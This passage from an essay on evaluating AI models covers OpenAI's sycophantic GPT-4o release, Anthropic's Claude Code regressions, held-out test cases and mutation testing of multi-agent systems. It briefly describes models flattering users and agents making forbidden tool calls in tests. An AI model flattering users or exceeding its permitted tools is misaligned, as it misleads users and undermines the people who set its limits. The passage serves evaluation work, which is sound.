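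Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, considers the decision to overrule the testers the biggest mistake, though that is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But OpenAI had an easier option than blocking the release. It could have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them, written a few dozen similar cases and run them on the old and new models. Users noticed the change within two days, so these cases would probably have revealed it too.

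OpenAI has since added evaluations of sycophancy to its release process. It has also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The new evaluations supply the missing cases, but they wouldn't have changed the decision to overrule the testers. The second commitment addresses that decision.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

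One of the three faults in Anthropic's account of Claude Code involved an instruction limiting how much the model wrote. Anthropic intended it for a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The instruction capped the length of final responses and allowed no more than 25 words between tool calls. It passed weeks of testing, and Anthropic shipped it with the model on 16 April.

Engineers found the 3% drop only later, when they used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. The drop affected both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor.

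The team could evidently have found the drop before release, because the company was able to run the necessary evaluations within days of shipping the line. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the original set was too narrow. Its size may have mattered too. The support team's 400 cases can't reliably detect a loss of three points, so a suite of that size could have missed the drop even if it covered the right tasks.

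In March, Anthropic lowered the default for reasoning effort even though its tests had shown a slight loss of quality. The company accepted the loss because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. The evaluation had measured the loss correctly, so a narrow suite doesn't explain the decision. The designers and the users disagreed about how much the loss mattered.

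No suite of prompts, however large, would have caught the bug that kept deleting the model's old reasoning in long-idle sessions. The bug lasted from 26 March until 10 April, and the automated tests that missed it included unit tests and end-to-end tests.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Many staff were also using a different build from the one customers had.

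More coding questions, each asked in a new session, would not have caught the bug. Catching it required a software test that advanced the clock, and someone would first have had to think of testing an old session. Before adding more prompts to the suite after an incident like this, a team should therefore ask whether it lacked a case, ignored a result or needed another kind of test.

### Why designers should still write cases

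Designers know what the system is supposed to do, and they can write cases that let a harness check for it. OpenAI had already stated that its models shouldn't be sycophantic. A few cases in which a user announces a reckless plan and asks for praise would have made that requirement part of the release decision.

Written cases can also cover rare harms before anyone is hurt. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle gave them an electric shock and asks how to return it. The assistant should tell them to stop using the kettle and alert the shop's safety staff before it discusses the refund. A random sample of 120 conversations will almost never include such a message.

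When a written case fails, the cause is usually easy to find. If a reply about a dangerous kettle omits the warning, the team can look at the part of the prompt about dangerous products. A real conversation might involve a late parcel, a missing receipt and an angry customer, and a reviewer could spend half an hour working out which of them confused the assistant, so it often makes sense to keep the real conversation and also write a short case that isolates the problem.

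### Outside authors and users' reports

Outside authors can still help, though Knight and Leveson's result limits how much. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict, though less often than programs from a single model. Majority voting in groups of five achieved 44% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. A team that uses a second model to write its cases can therefore expect some benefit, but should not count it as an independent judge.

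When people write the test cases, it probably matters more that they have different knowledge than that they are different people. Another engineer who reads the same policy page may misread the same sentence, while someone from the returns desk knows that people send kettles back without the box or in another kettle's box. *What leads to a confirmatory or disconfirmatory behavior* suggests having project members review one another's test suites and dividing the test design among several testers, although its evidence comes from a single setting. Authors should also write the expected answer before they see the prompt or the assistant's reply. Konstantinou and colleagues' results suggest that this order matters, at least for models, and it takes no extra work. A list of capabilities like CheckList's can help any author look beyond the obvious cases.

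Users report situations that the system's designers did not imagine. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples helped it find and fix its three faults. But users report problems only after the harm has occurred, and Anthropic at first found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a live session, but an automated process may run several more tasks before anyone notices.

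Users can also be wrong about what a good answer is. If a customer gives a thumbs-down to a correct refusal and the team labels the refusal as a failure, an assistant that pays undeserved refunds will score higher on the suite. OpenAI's use of ratings in training had a similar effect. A complaint is a good source for a case's input, but someone should judge the right answer separately.

### Hidden cases held by another team

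If another team keeps some of the cases, it is harder for the builders to tune the assistant to those cases or delete them. The shop's complaints department could keep 60 cases, run them on each candidate and report only the score for each topic. Only that department could retire a case. With so few cases, this check would reveal only large drops in performance.

Having a separate department own some of the test cases doesn't correct a misunderstanding it shares with the builders. If the complaints department also mistakenly believes that the returns window starts at dispatch, the system will pass the department's hidden cases as well as the builders' own. The department's staff deal with angry customers all day and might expect more generous refunds than the policy allows, so the owner of the policy should settle disputed labels.

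A company too small for a second team can at least make deletions visible by requiring anyone who removes a case after seeing the results to record the reason and report the scores with and without it. For the ten deleted refund cases, the people deciding on the release would then see a ten-point loss with the cases included alongside the supposed three-point gain without them, and someone would have to explain the difference.

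### Inserting faults on purpose

None of these remedies measures how much the team's suite would catch. Programmers estimate this with mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, insert one small fault into each and count how many of the faulty copies fail the tests. Bhardwaj proposes inserting faults into an AI agent's prompt, tools, model or context.

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) inserted faults into ten systems in which several agents share the work, to check whether the tests caught them. In one customer-service system, a first agent passes each request either to an agent that answers questions or to one that changes seat bookings. One fault might cut the link to the question-answering agent, and another might let that agent change bookings, which the design forbids.

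They made 1,084 faulty copies, covering fourteen kinds of fault, and tested them with suites that imitate common practice. They ran each test three times because the agents don't behave the same way every time. A structural fault counted as caught if the tools used, the handoffs between agents or the attempts to use forbidden tools differed from normal in at least two runs. A permission fault counted as caught only if the system made a forbidden tool call during the test.

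| Suite | How it chose its tests | Structural faults caught | Permission faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style | Parts of the system close to the starting point | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| Task-based | One or two tests for each agent | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| Random | A tenth of all possible tests | 48.8% | 40.1% |

The developer-style suite caught every fault that took away a tool an agent needed, which supports the view that designers' cases are good at checking basic functions. It caught only 28% of faults that removed a restriction, because an agent rarely tries something forbidden unless a test pushes it to. This low rate matches the bias towards tests of expected behaviour, but real developers didn't write the suite; Kahani and Bagherzadeh selected its tests by a simple rule. The suites also differed in size, so the ranking may partly reflect how many tests each contained.

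A fourth suite, with a test for every agent, link, permission and prohibition, caught 100% of the faults. That score was guaranteed because the study counted only faults that this suite could detect. The other suites' percentages are therefore shares of the faults the fourth suite can detect, and the systems could have other faults that none of the four would catch.

The support team could make 20 faulty copies of its assistant. One might be missing the line about gift cards, another might count 40 days instead of 30, and a third might be able to issue refunds without looking up the order. The team would also test five unchanged copies. If the release gate blocks 15 of the faulty copies but also one of the unchanged ones, it may have blocked some of the 15 by chance. The five faulty copies that pass are the most useful result, because each shows where the suite needs another case.

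The score of 15 out of 20 is much weaker evidence, because somebody chose the faults. If the people who wrote the cases also choose the faults, they will tend to pick ones they have already thought of testing, and the suite will look better than it is. None of Kahani and Bagherzadeh's fourteen kinds of fault was designed to make a system flatter its users, so a suite that caught them all could still have missed something like the GPT-4o update.

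Real faults from the past are a useful addition because nobody designed them to suit the tests. Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer this way, running it on the changes that had introduced the idle-session bug. With Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug, but with Opus 4.6 it didn't. The support team could run its suite on old prompts that led to complaints, after removing the cases it wrote in response to them. It could also ask the returns desk to suggest further faults. The experiment would still leave out any fault that customers hadn't reported and colleagues hadn't thought of.
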